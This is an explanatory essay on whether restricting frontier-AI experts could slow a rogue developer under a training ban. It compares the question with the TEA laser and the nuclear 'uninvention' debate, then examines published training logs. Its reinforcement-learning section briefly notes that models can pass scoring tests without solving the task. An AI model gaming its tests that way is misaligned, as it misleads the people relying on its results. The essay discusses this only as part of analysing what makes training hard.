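# Tacit knowledge of frontier AI training and whether restricting experts could slow its spread

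## What tacit knowledge is and what restricting experts would mean

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot. It passes from one person to another mainly through practice and personal contact. People can write down explicit knowledge, then store and copy it without its author present, as with a textbook, a circuit diagram or a file of computer code. Most skilled work draws on both kinds of knowledge.

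Scholars of weapons proliferation took up the distinction decades ago. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb. Some people think something similar about frontier AI training, which means producing a model at or near the highest capability of its time. In their view, much of the ability to do this exists only in the unwritten knowledge and habits of staff at a handful of companies. If they are right, governments that wanted to stop frontier training could restrict people as well as computer chips.

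### Polanyi's idea

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain and who summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis (2013) writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi had a political motive. He feared state planning of science, and held that the knowledge of how to do research was too personal for any state to possess. A plan to restrict AI experts relies on much the same premise. A government has to get from people what it cannot get from documents, and border guards can stop people from travelling.

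"Tacit" can mean either that nobody *has* written the knowledge down or that nobody *could*, and the difference matters for policy. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) took the stronger view, arguing that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle. His example was the letter *x* in algebra. A pupil has to grasp that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, and on Tuesday as on Monday, but that a capital *X* may mean something else. Anyone who tries to write out all such rules ends up with a list of past uses of *x*, which is no guide to the next one. Later writers on management instead treated tacit knowledge as something that firms can convert into explicit knowledge. *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge* condemns this reading as a misrepresentation of Polanyi.

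Both kinds exist, and they last for different lengths of time. Knowledge that nobody has got round to writing down may be written down tomorrow, so a claim that a skill is tacit should always say when it applied. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers then built the skill into a machine, which laboratories now buy and train their staff to use.

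### The TEA laser

Collins's own study of the TEA laser is the best-known evidence that tacit knowledge slows the spread of a technology. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which most specialists had thought impossible. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. The device was small, its parts cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Success was easy to recognise because the beam of a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

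Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped involved somebody moving for a longer stay. Intermediaries were no use unless they had built a laser themselves. Respondents twice described failing to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

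Some of these failures happened because one wire was too long. A circuit diagram shows the wire between two parts only as a line, without specifying its length. People working from the diagram put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, too far from the top electrode. The long wire needed to connect them had a high inductance (it resisted sudden changes in current), so the laser would not fire. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode, and they copied it, whether or not they knew what it was for.

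Instructions could also mislead by implying that the work needed more precision than it did. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A recipient found this impossible and lost perhaps six months. But another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

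### How researchers infer that knowledge is tacit

Researchers cannot observe tacit knowledge directly, so they infer it in two ways. The more direct way is to watch experts exercise judgment that they cannot state as a rule. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory looked at somebody else's laser and saw that its success depended on the inductance of a transformer, a part that people then thought unimportant. He could say only that previous experience had let him see it. Another builder told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the more advanced version worked.

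The other way is to find that copying from documents fails, as it did with the TEA laser and the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, but according to Dennis, builders elsewhere often could not make one without help from one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to help build his.

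This second inference is weaker than it looks, because copying can also fail through ordinary concealment, and Collins found plenty of it. Competing laboratories showed visitors only part of the apparatus, or answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. One of the Canadians told him that published articles never contained enough for anyone else to repeat the work. Such knowledge is secret rather than tacit, and an employee could pass it on in an afternoon. Collins also conceded that he had probably picked an unusually favourable case, a new experimental field in which nobody had learned the tricks as a student, and Pinch (2013) later questioned some of the examples behind his wider claims about tacit knowledge. Contact was also not the only way to succeed, since a British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced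 version.

Work on AI has started to use the term in a weaker sense. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), which is about getting software to reproduce machine-learning papers, defines tacit knowledge as the decisions that a paper alone does not settle but that can be recovered with more resources. Some can be recovered from the code of related papers, others by running the program and reading its logs, and others by surveying common practice in the field. A competent team could do all of this without an expert. If most of the knowledge behind frontier training is like this, restricting experts will achieve much less than the laser story suggests.

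### How developers train a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. Staff first collect enormous quantities of text, code and other data, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and decide on the mixture. They then run small-scale experiments, because trying every idea at full size would be too expensive. In an ablation, for instance, they remove or change one ingredient of a small model and measure the effect. They use scaling laws, which are regularities in how performance improves with size, to predict whether a gain will hold in the large model. Pretraining is the full-size run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months while the model learns to predict the next fragment of its data. Post-training then makes the model useful.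 Developers train it further on good examples and on people's judgments of its answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

Much of the effort in developing a frontier model lies outside the final training run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a computing cost of $5.6 million for the final run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and ablation experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, though the hardware served other projects too.

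### How the ability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of models, methods and skills from those who first had them to others. It happens in at least five ways. Developers publish papers and code, and some release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Rivals replicate results from what they can learn about them, and just knowing that a result is possible saves some of the search. Spies and insiders steal models and methods, and staff take their skills to new employers. Finally, a developer can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

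These routes transfer different things. A thief who takes a model's weights gets a working model at once and avoids costs that Sella Nevo, one of the RAND study's authors, estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars or more in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. But the thief does not learn how to build the next model. Distillation also transfers much of a model's behaviour but little of the skill that produced it. Of the five routes, only staff moves reliably bring over people who have done the work, so controls on people would have most of their effect there, and none on open-weight models that have already been widely downloaded.

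### Insights and know-how

What the staff carry with them is itself of two kinds. An algorithmic insight is a technique or design idea that makes training, or the resulting model, better. Training know-how is the mostly tacit skill of planning, running and rescuing a large training run. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" more broadly, to cover design know-how and practical implementations as well.)

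Insights about AI training can be very small. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2025 that many of them are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as reported in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. The price presumably reflects the experiments needed to find the right lines, since copying them costs nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such an idea can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of somebody's screen. Small ideas can also be important. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is simple enough to explain over the telephone, and by one estimate it cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold.

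Know-how, by contrast, takes practice to acquire, usually alongside someone who already has it. This makes the expert's time the bottleneck, as *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) observes of tacit knowledge in general. Even an explicit recipe takes some know-how to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out.

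The boundary between insights and know-how is blurred in places. A training pipeline, for example, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is explicit but too much to pass on in a conversation. Still, insights and know-how call for very different controls. A government that wants to keep an insight secret has to prevent every leak for as long as the secret matters. It can slow the spread of know-how even if some information leaks, provided that it stops experienced people from spending months inside organisations it wants to keep that know-how from.

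### The question

If some AI development were banned, would controls on a few hundred people delay a rogue developer, and if so, by how much and compared with what?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft of the ban. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, keep all but the smallest clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities, and forbid research that advances towards superintelligence. A rogue developer is any state, company or group that trains AI in breach of such a ban. Scher and colleagues worry about both countries outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects inside it. The difference matters a lot for restricting experts, because a secret project in a country with leading AI companies may already have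 the experts it needs.

The premise that only a few hundred people have this expertise needs testing. The entrepreneur Naveen Rao, quoted in The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future*, thinks that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict. The two estimates are for different groups, and restricting only the smaller group may leave a rogue developer plenty of people to hire from the larger one.

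Personnel controls could limit where experts travel and whom they work for, or bind them to secrecy. A government could also require security vetting and have employers divide up projects so that few people know the whole. It could interview researchers regularly, protect whistleblowers, or pay experts to do other work.

A fair estimate of the delay from restricting experts compares a rogue developer with the same developer under the same ban and with the same chips, but free to hire and consult anyone. Comparing it with a world without a ban would credit the personnel controls with delay that the chip limits caused. It also matters whether the developer wants to match an existing model or surpass it, since published work and open-weight models help much more with matching.

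Delay is the right thing to measure, because hardly anyone expects a shortage of tacit knowledge to stop a determined state for good. Dennis calls it a "show slower", because a weapons programme without such knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, they guess that the next closest actor would catch up, probably in a couple of years. They think dismantling the existing chips and the industry that makes them might set a country back by a decade or more. A six-month delay from personnel controls would help a coalition that needed time to find a secret project and act against it, but it would do little for one that hoped to hold a ban for decades.

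## The view that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the fullest argument that a technology can fade along with its experts, using the case of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted it almost unchanged as a chapter of *Knowing Machines*. They were attacking a conventional view about disarmament, that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the knowledge of how to make it will always exist. A group of prominent American scholars had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that what physicists have written down will survive, but denied that it is enough to make a bomb.

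### The argument

Their reasoning has four steps.

1. Designing and building a nuclear weapon takes judgment as well as written knowledge. Designers have to know which calculations to trust, which approximations to make and which defects matter.
2. Designers gain this judgment through years of practice, and younger ones learn it by working beside older ones.
3. Skills that nobody practises decay. If design and production stopped for long enough (MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest two generations), the last people with the judgment would die without successors.
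4. Later builders would still have textbooks, diagrams and perhaps some old weapons, but they could not simply copy them. They would have to reinvent much of the technology.

The last step also assumes that recovering a lost skill is about as hard as developing it the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why it should be easier, since there is no complete set of instructions to follow. They give the example of archaeologists who believe they have recovered the art of making Stone Age flint tools, which industrial societies lost long ago. Nobody can be sure that they work the flint as their ancestors did, but they now make the tools.

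MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that a later state could re-create nuclear weapons, but they claimed that after a halt of two generations, the time and cost would be something like those of the original task. They took no view on whether such a long halt was likely or desirable.

### What the designers know

The first piece of evidence for this view is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new recruits lectures that already contained the essential idea of the bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join because he thought the rest would be easy once the nuclear material was available. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on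 engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be routine.

The physicists badly underestimated the job, but that doesn't show that the knowledge they lacked was tacit. Some of it consisted of facts nobody had yet measured, such as a property of plutonium that forced them to abandon one design in 1944. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of the rest might have been written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering that the physicists didn't have, but they tentatively conclude otherwise from the historical record.

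Their interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, which kept to unclassified matters, bear more directly on tacit knowledge. By the late 1980s American designers relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but the designers said these did not contain most of what they knew. One said that the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. The laboratories considered a prediction of a bomb's explosive power pretty good if it came within 25 percent of the result. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of the craft but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

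A new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One interviewee put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy in the late 1980s, while Dennis puts the number at only fifty at the height of the Cold War. These are informal counts by insiders, and none is reliable enough to depend on. They also leave out the people who machined the materials and assembled the weapons. Dennis points out that these workers had tacit knowledge of their own, without which there would have been no working weapons.

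The designers had an interest in stressing their own judgment, because many were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and their case was stronger if computers could not replace testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been glad to hear that their programs were sufficient. A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly optimised weapons, where small errors could cause failure. Simpler and heavier weapons could tolerate larger errors. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what it takes to work at the frontier of weapons design than of what it takes to make a first bomb.

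There is also some direct evidence of judgment weakening during the three years from 1958 when the United States voluntarily stopped testing. Older laboratory staff remembered that confidence in the computer programs grew during the pause, especially among younger people once some of the senior ones had left. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. Three years is a short time for judgment to weaken, and it is also worrying that the people concerned became more confident as it did.

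### Programmes that began with somebody else's design

If documents were enough, a country that obtained a good description of a working bomb should have been able to build one quickly once it had the nuclear material. Several programmes came close to testing this.

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb with documents from the American programme but without the people who had developed the original. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the United States would drop on Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying it was safer than relying on his own team's design. The copy still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the original. Officials questioned Khariton's request for 70 people for his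 laboratory, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. It did save some effort elsewhere, because the Soviet team could pursue fewer approaches in parallel.

Britain had both documents and people. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. After the United States cut off cooperation in 1946, they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the American work. But they had been scattered across the laboratory and had no experience of whole areas of the work. They could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but often did not know how to make the parts. Planners had initially expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all British atomic research. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over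 1,000 of them working on weapons. The team also changed the design twice, so the bomb Britain tested that year was no longer a copy of the American one.

The United States founded the Livermore laboratory in California in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Livermore's staff had access to all of Los Alamos's data and diagrams, but few of them had designed a weapon before, and bad relations between the laboratories made personal collaboration difficult. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and one left the tower that had held the device still standing. Its first successful test came in March 1955.

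| Programme | Start | First successful test | What it began with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1945 | Published and wartime physics |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed stolen description, but no contact with the designers |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| Livermore | 1952 | 1955 | Los Alamos's documents and American nuclear material |
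| France | 1955 | 1960 | Some people who had produced nuclear material, but not designed weapons |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet help with reactors and training, but little with weapons |

The dates in the table are from MacKenzie and Spinardi. They found that Britain's was the only programme after 1945 that could draw on extensive personal contact with a successful design team. Yet Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had no such contact, and this makes it hard to measure the value of experts from the dates. Other factors probably mattered more. Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, while the British one had fewer resources and struggled to get other government bodies to release skilled staff.

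The dates are also weak evidence because every foreign programme had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, a vast industrial task, and nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. MacKenzie and Spinardi say outright that the record cannot show that "it takes x years to design a nuclear weapon". Livermore is the exception, since it could use American stocks. It took about two and a half years to get a success, but it had deliberately tried unfamiliar designs, so its early failures are poor evidence about copying. By contrast, MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the first tests of all the foreign programmes seem to have worked. The need for unwritten skill evidently did not stop any of these countries permanently, though they had to do a great deal of work to acquire it.

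Pakistan may be the best case for the view that documents alone do little. According to news reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan the blueprints of a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this did very little to speed up Pakistan's work. Although the design had reportedly worked in a Chinese test, Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it.

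Later steps may depend less on tacit knowledge than the first one does. Four countries followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them made the change faster. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were also more confident that written knowledge covered this step.

### Slowing without stopping

Dennis draws a weaker conclusion from much the same history, and it is easier to defend. His "show slower" argument only requires that a lack of experienced people cause a delay that other governments can use for diplomacy or economic pressure. It doesn't require anyone to forget what they know. Dennis expects it to be difficult to stop a state that has money, time and a civil nuclear industry and makes a bomb its priority, and he cites North Korea.

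His claim also explains why equipment can be of little use to a buyer. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis asks who in Libya could have operated it, and suspects that the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill it needed.

MacKenzie and Spinardi reach a similar position. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and may add some stability. They suggest that after a long halt, rebuilding might take so much effort that intelligence agencies would detect it before it succeeded. On this account, the benefit of losing these skills depends on someone watching for attempts to rebuild and being able to act.

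Some gaps in know-how close quickly. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iran's uranium-enrichment programme lost a number of machines because of a small assembly mistake. The engineers had plenty of documents but were baffled at first. They found the cause by trial and error, which probably took some weeks. If most of what experts know is like this, a programme without them would suffer many small delays. Whether these add up to months or years depends on how many problems there are and whether people can work on them in parallel.

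### Objections and replies

Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos argues that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread across specialists in many fields, rather than held by a few dozen designers. These specialists also need what he calls transactional knowledge, which allows the specialties to work together. He thinks this knowledge changes when test explosions stop, rather than simply vanishing. This counts against a secondary claim of MacKenzie and Spinardi, that a test ban could cause an "accidental uninvention" even while the weapons still existed. It weakens their main claim much less, because Sims accepts that uninvention could follow within a generation or two if all weapons work ended.

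His point matters for controls on experts. If the knowledge is spread across many specialists, losing a few designers does a country less harm than one would expect from how few designers it has. But a rogue programme that hires a few of them also gains less, because it still has to fill the other specialties and get everyone to work together. This fits the British experience, in which twenty-odd veterans of Los Alamos did not bring with them everything the laboratory could do.

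Critics of this view often cite the Nth Country Experiment, described by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents. In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team could communicate with its supervisors only in writing, so that nobody's reactions would give anything away. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design they considered credible without a test. They had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb from 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order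 as Hiroshima.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) draws the usual lesson that the real constraint was nuclear material, not scientific know-how. This lesson has some merit, since three able people with no apprenticeship got at least as far as a plausible design. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a trained designer can make a start.

But the evidence that the design would have worked is thin. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, read the heavily censored official report and found that Livermore's own reviewers had doubts. The reviewers' calculations, which used programs the three physicists did not have, disagreed with the team's figures, and the reviewers thought the team's confidence in the expected explosive power was unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that nobody without access to classified information knows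 whether the design would have worked. The best evidence that it would have is Frank's remark, a recollection from decades later.

The team also had help beyond open sources. Nautilus reports that when they wanted to know the result of an experiment, they wrote a description and sent it through an intermediary to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. A real newcomer would have had to build and run those experiments, and much of a designer's judgment comes from doing so. When asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, and noted that the three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates.

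Above all, they built nothing. Their plan assumed laboratories, factories, a reactor and several hundred people to run them. As Wellerstein says, a design on paper leaves out producing the material, making and assembling the parts, and surviving the process. The British had trouble at those stages, although they knew from the start what the finished bomb should look like. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that *design* needs an apprenticeship, at least for a basic weapon, but provides almost no evidence about manufacture.

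Another objection is that later builders have an advantage over the pioneers because they know that a bomb is possible and roughly which approaches worked. The British test of 1952 helped persuade the French that a country need not be a superpower to build a bomb, and China's test in 1964 had a similar effect on developing countries. MacKenzie and Spinardi grant all this. They find it hard to imagine that people would ever stop believing a bomb is feasible, and they accept that this belief alone makes reinvention more likely.

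Later builders can also buy computers, software and precision equipment that the first laboratories had to make for themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi respond with the example of Iraq, whose programme international inspectors dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had money, a fairly large technical workforce, a good collection of published research and a great deal of imported equipment. Yet after roughly fifteen years it had neither a bomb nor a final design, and one assessment called its lack of skilled personnel its "nuclear Achilles heel". The example is decent support for their argument, but Iraq also faced other obstacles. An Israeli air raid in 1981 disabled the reactor that was probably meant to supply its plutonium, which left it with a harder route, and other countries intercepted some of its purchases.

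People also learn some of the relevant skills outside weapons laboratories. Workers in civil nuclear power learn to handle the same materials, and other military and civilian industries teach some of the remaining skills. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Instead, they sent their own scientists abroad for training, often in peaceful nuclear technology, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at one American national laboratory. This weakens the argument for uninvention, because people would still learn part of the craft in a world that gave up nuclear weapons but kept nuclear power. It also shows a limit of controls on people, since a government that watched only its retired weapons designers would have missed the foreign scientists who came to train.

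MacKenzie and Spinardi are least confident that their argument applies to crude bombs. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen nuclear material could make one with ordinary equipment. Teller dismissed the idea. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, arguing that the group would need specialists in several fields, including people with practical experience of the materials. No one is known to have tried. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper version of their argument, that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. So even if their argument is right about advanced weapons, it may not hold for crude ones.

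For these reasons they do not think that the loss of skills would be enough by itself. Governments would also have to control nuclear materials, and states would have to stop wanting the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, develops this into a broader account in which irreversibility is a matter of degree. It ranges from a state that has dismantled its warheads but kept everything else to one that has also given up the means of making them. To make disarmament harder to reverse, a state has to take apart a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Ritchie still expects that a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, would probably manage it.

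### What the argument needs

Uninvention in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense depends on several conditions, each of which researchers could check for frontier AI training. Dennis's weaker claim does not require a worldwide halt to practice, but it also fails if newcomers can learn the missing skills quickly or get them elsewhere.

- Documents are not enough. A capable team with the papers, the code and the open-weight models, but with nobody who has trained a frontier model, should fail or fall well behind a similar team that has such people.
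- The missing skills take years to learn. If a good team can replace them through a few weeks or months of trial and error, losing the experts causes little delay.
- Few people have the skills, and neighbouring work does not teach them. For AI, the equivalent of civil nuclear power might be training smaller models or running large computing systems for other purposes.
- The skills stay in people. Know-how that has moved into software or equipment remains available after the experts have gone.
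- Practice stops everywhere, for a generation or two. Any work that a ban still permits must not keep the skills alive.
- Nothing cruder would do. A rogue developer that can achieve its aims with a model well short of the frontier does not need frontier skills.
- Rebuilding takes long enough for other states to notice and respond. That depends on how well they control the physical inputs, which for AI means chips, and on whether they still want to enforce the ban.

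## The view that a few hundred people hold the know-how of frontier training

The view that only a few hundred people have the know-how to train frontier models combines two claims. The first is that training a large model takes practical skills that papers leave out. The evidence for this is fairly good, because several developers have published records of what went wrong in their training runs. The second is that very few people have learned these skills, and the evidence for that is mostly statements by people who hire them.

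Most technical papers include little about the craft of training models. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which trains and hosts open models, points out that published reports show only what worked. They make the choices look obvious in hindsight and leave out the bugs, instabilities and late-night debugging.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception. This long report covers six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which also released the training logs. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), its pretraining took about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly twice the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A rogue developer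 would have to complete at least a run of this kind, although the model is not the most capable of its time.

### What the craft consists of

Developers have to decide which data to train a model on and in what proportions, and small experiments can be misleading. The *K2-Horizon* team compared three mixtures of data. The one that did best in models of 1.5 billion parameters was, according to the team's projections, the worst of the three for a model of 32 billion. Mathematics and examples of instructions help a small model quickly but soon stop helping, while a larger model keeps gaining from ordinary web text. Relying on the small experiments would have led the team to the wrong mixture, though it would have lowered the projected average benchmark score by only about two points. The team also found it very valuable to read randomly chosen documents, which uncovered many faults in its data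 pipeline. Instructions for this are hard to write because the reader doesn't know in advance what fault to look for.

Developers also have to choose settings that they cannot afford to test at full size. The learning rate governs how much each step of training changes the parameters, and the batch size is the amount of data the model processes before each change. The *K2-Horizon* team found that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of active parameters, so a model with four times as many needs half the rate. The batch size took more judgment. The team started from a value close to the one DeepSeek had used for V3 and tested scaled-down versions on three small models. Halving the batch reduced the error on the training data by 3 to 5 percent. On other text, the error fell by about 1 percent in one model and 0.4 percent in another, and rose slightly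 in the third. Based on these mixed results, the team chose to halve the batch for its largest run.

Training a large model also means splitting it across many chips, and the best way to split it depends on the machines. Each *K2-Horizon* server had eight chips with very fast links to each other and slower links to other servers. The engineers therefore used methods of splitting that need constant communication only within a server. They rejected another common method because it would have left chips idle too much of the time.

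New chips bring new problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pretraining on 504 chips, describes several that the developers of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, faced as early users of Nvidia's B200 chips. Some essential software did not yet support the chips. Fixing a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7 percent faster. A fault in loading the data made the run take more than eight hours to start.

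OpenAI had to relearn part of the job too. An online note titled *GPT-4.5* quotes its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and systems as GPT-4. But by then OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. So people with recent experience are valuable to a company that wants to advance the frontier, but less so to a rogue developer that is content to match an older model on older chips, because other people have already solved most of the problems it would face.

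In reinforcement learning, much of the skill is in setting tasks and scoring the results. A program that scores a model's code by running tests will also reward a model that passes the tests without solving the problem, so the designer has to foresee such tricks. Training can also go wrong without them. When the *K2-Horizon* team applied its recipe for mathematics to its smallest model, the model's answers lost their variety, which engineers call entropy collapse. A model has little to learn from attempts that are all alike. The team worked around the problem by alternating between mathematics and coding. There is less public evidence of tacit skill in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, and it consists mostly of isolated cases like this one.

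### What the training logs record

During pretraining, engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. It should fall fairly smoothly, but sometimes it spikes, and somebody has to judge whether the spike will pass or ruin the run. If it looks dangerous, they go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from an earlier step, and train again from there. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the same university's previous model, describes how the team let training continue through one narrow spike but went back to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones.

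Engineers training the largest *K2-Horizon* model got a lot of practice at recovering from problems. They went back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a spike in the loss, and once discarded 4,217 steps of training. A program restarted the run whenever the loss stayed too high for ten steps in a row, but this did not always work. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Training resumed from a checkpoint some fifty steps earlier, but over ten attempts the loss kept jumping at almost the same place. The run got past it only after a rollback of about 3,500 steps. It had similar trouble a little further on, where it resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback worked. The team had deliberately given the program no rule for such cases, so that after repeated failures an engineer would step in and decide how far to go back.

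Other warning signs are just as ambiguous. One of the smaller models in the family dropped about 28 points on a test of knowledge and reasoning with no spike in the training loss, and its score had recovered by the next test. An engineer who overreacted to the drop would have discarded useful training.

Theory does not yet offer much help with loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that some spikes depend on individual tokens and their context, but that skipping the data that set off a spike only postpones the next failure by a few steps, because the model is still unstable. The engineers are in a similar position to the laser builder who told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of his own machine. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a course for people who already know supercomputing, likewise teaches practical lessons from real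 runs rather than surveying the field. However, such a course also lets newcomers learn some of the craft without an apprenticeship.

All this is good evidence that training takes judgment, but not that few people have it. The team got past step 199,555 by restarting from earlier checkpoints until one worked, and a novice could have done the same with some extra computing.

Better monitoring tools can also replace some of the judgment. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes detailed monitoring that helped its developers trace three recurring kinds of instability. After they dealt with these, the loss spiked only once in the whole run. In one kind, some of the model's specialised sub-networks stopped working properly while the usual statistics still looked healthy. Somebody had to suspect that those statistics could mislead, but other teams can now detect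 the problem just by installing the same monitoring.

Thousands of chips work in lockstep during training, so a single failure can stop them all. *SCOUT* (2026) explains that engineers can often clear a software fault by restarting the program, but have to repair, replace or exclude a faulty machine. They therefore need to find out quickly which kind of fault they have.

Meta's OPT-175B, released in 2022, shows how much work this used to be. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company announced that it was publishing the full day-to-day logbook so that others could build on its work. A forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes the logbook as 114 pages on months of round-the-clock work by nine people. They had 992 chips and, according to *OPT*, a summary of Meta's paper, restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months,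 on top of an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts. According to a calculation in another set of notes, *OPT-175B*, the job was running only 52 to 59 percent of the time.

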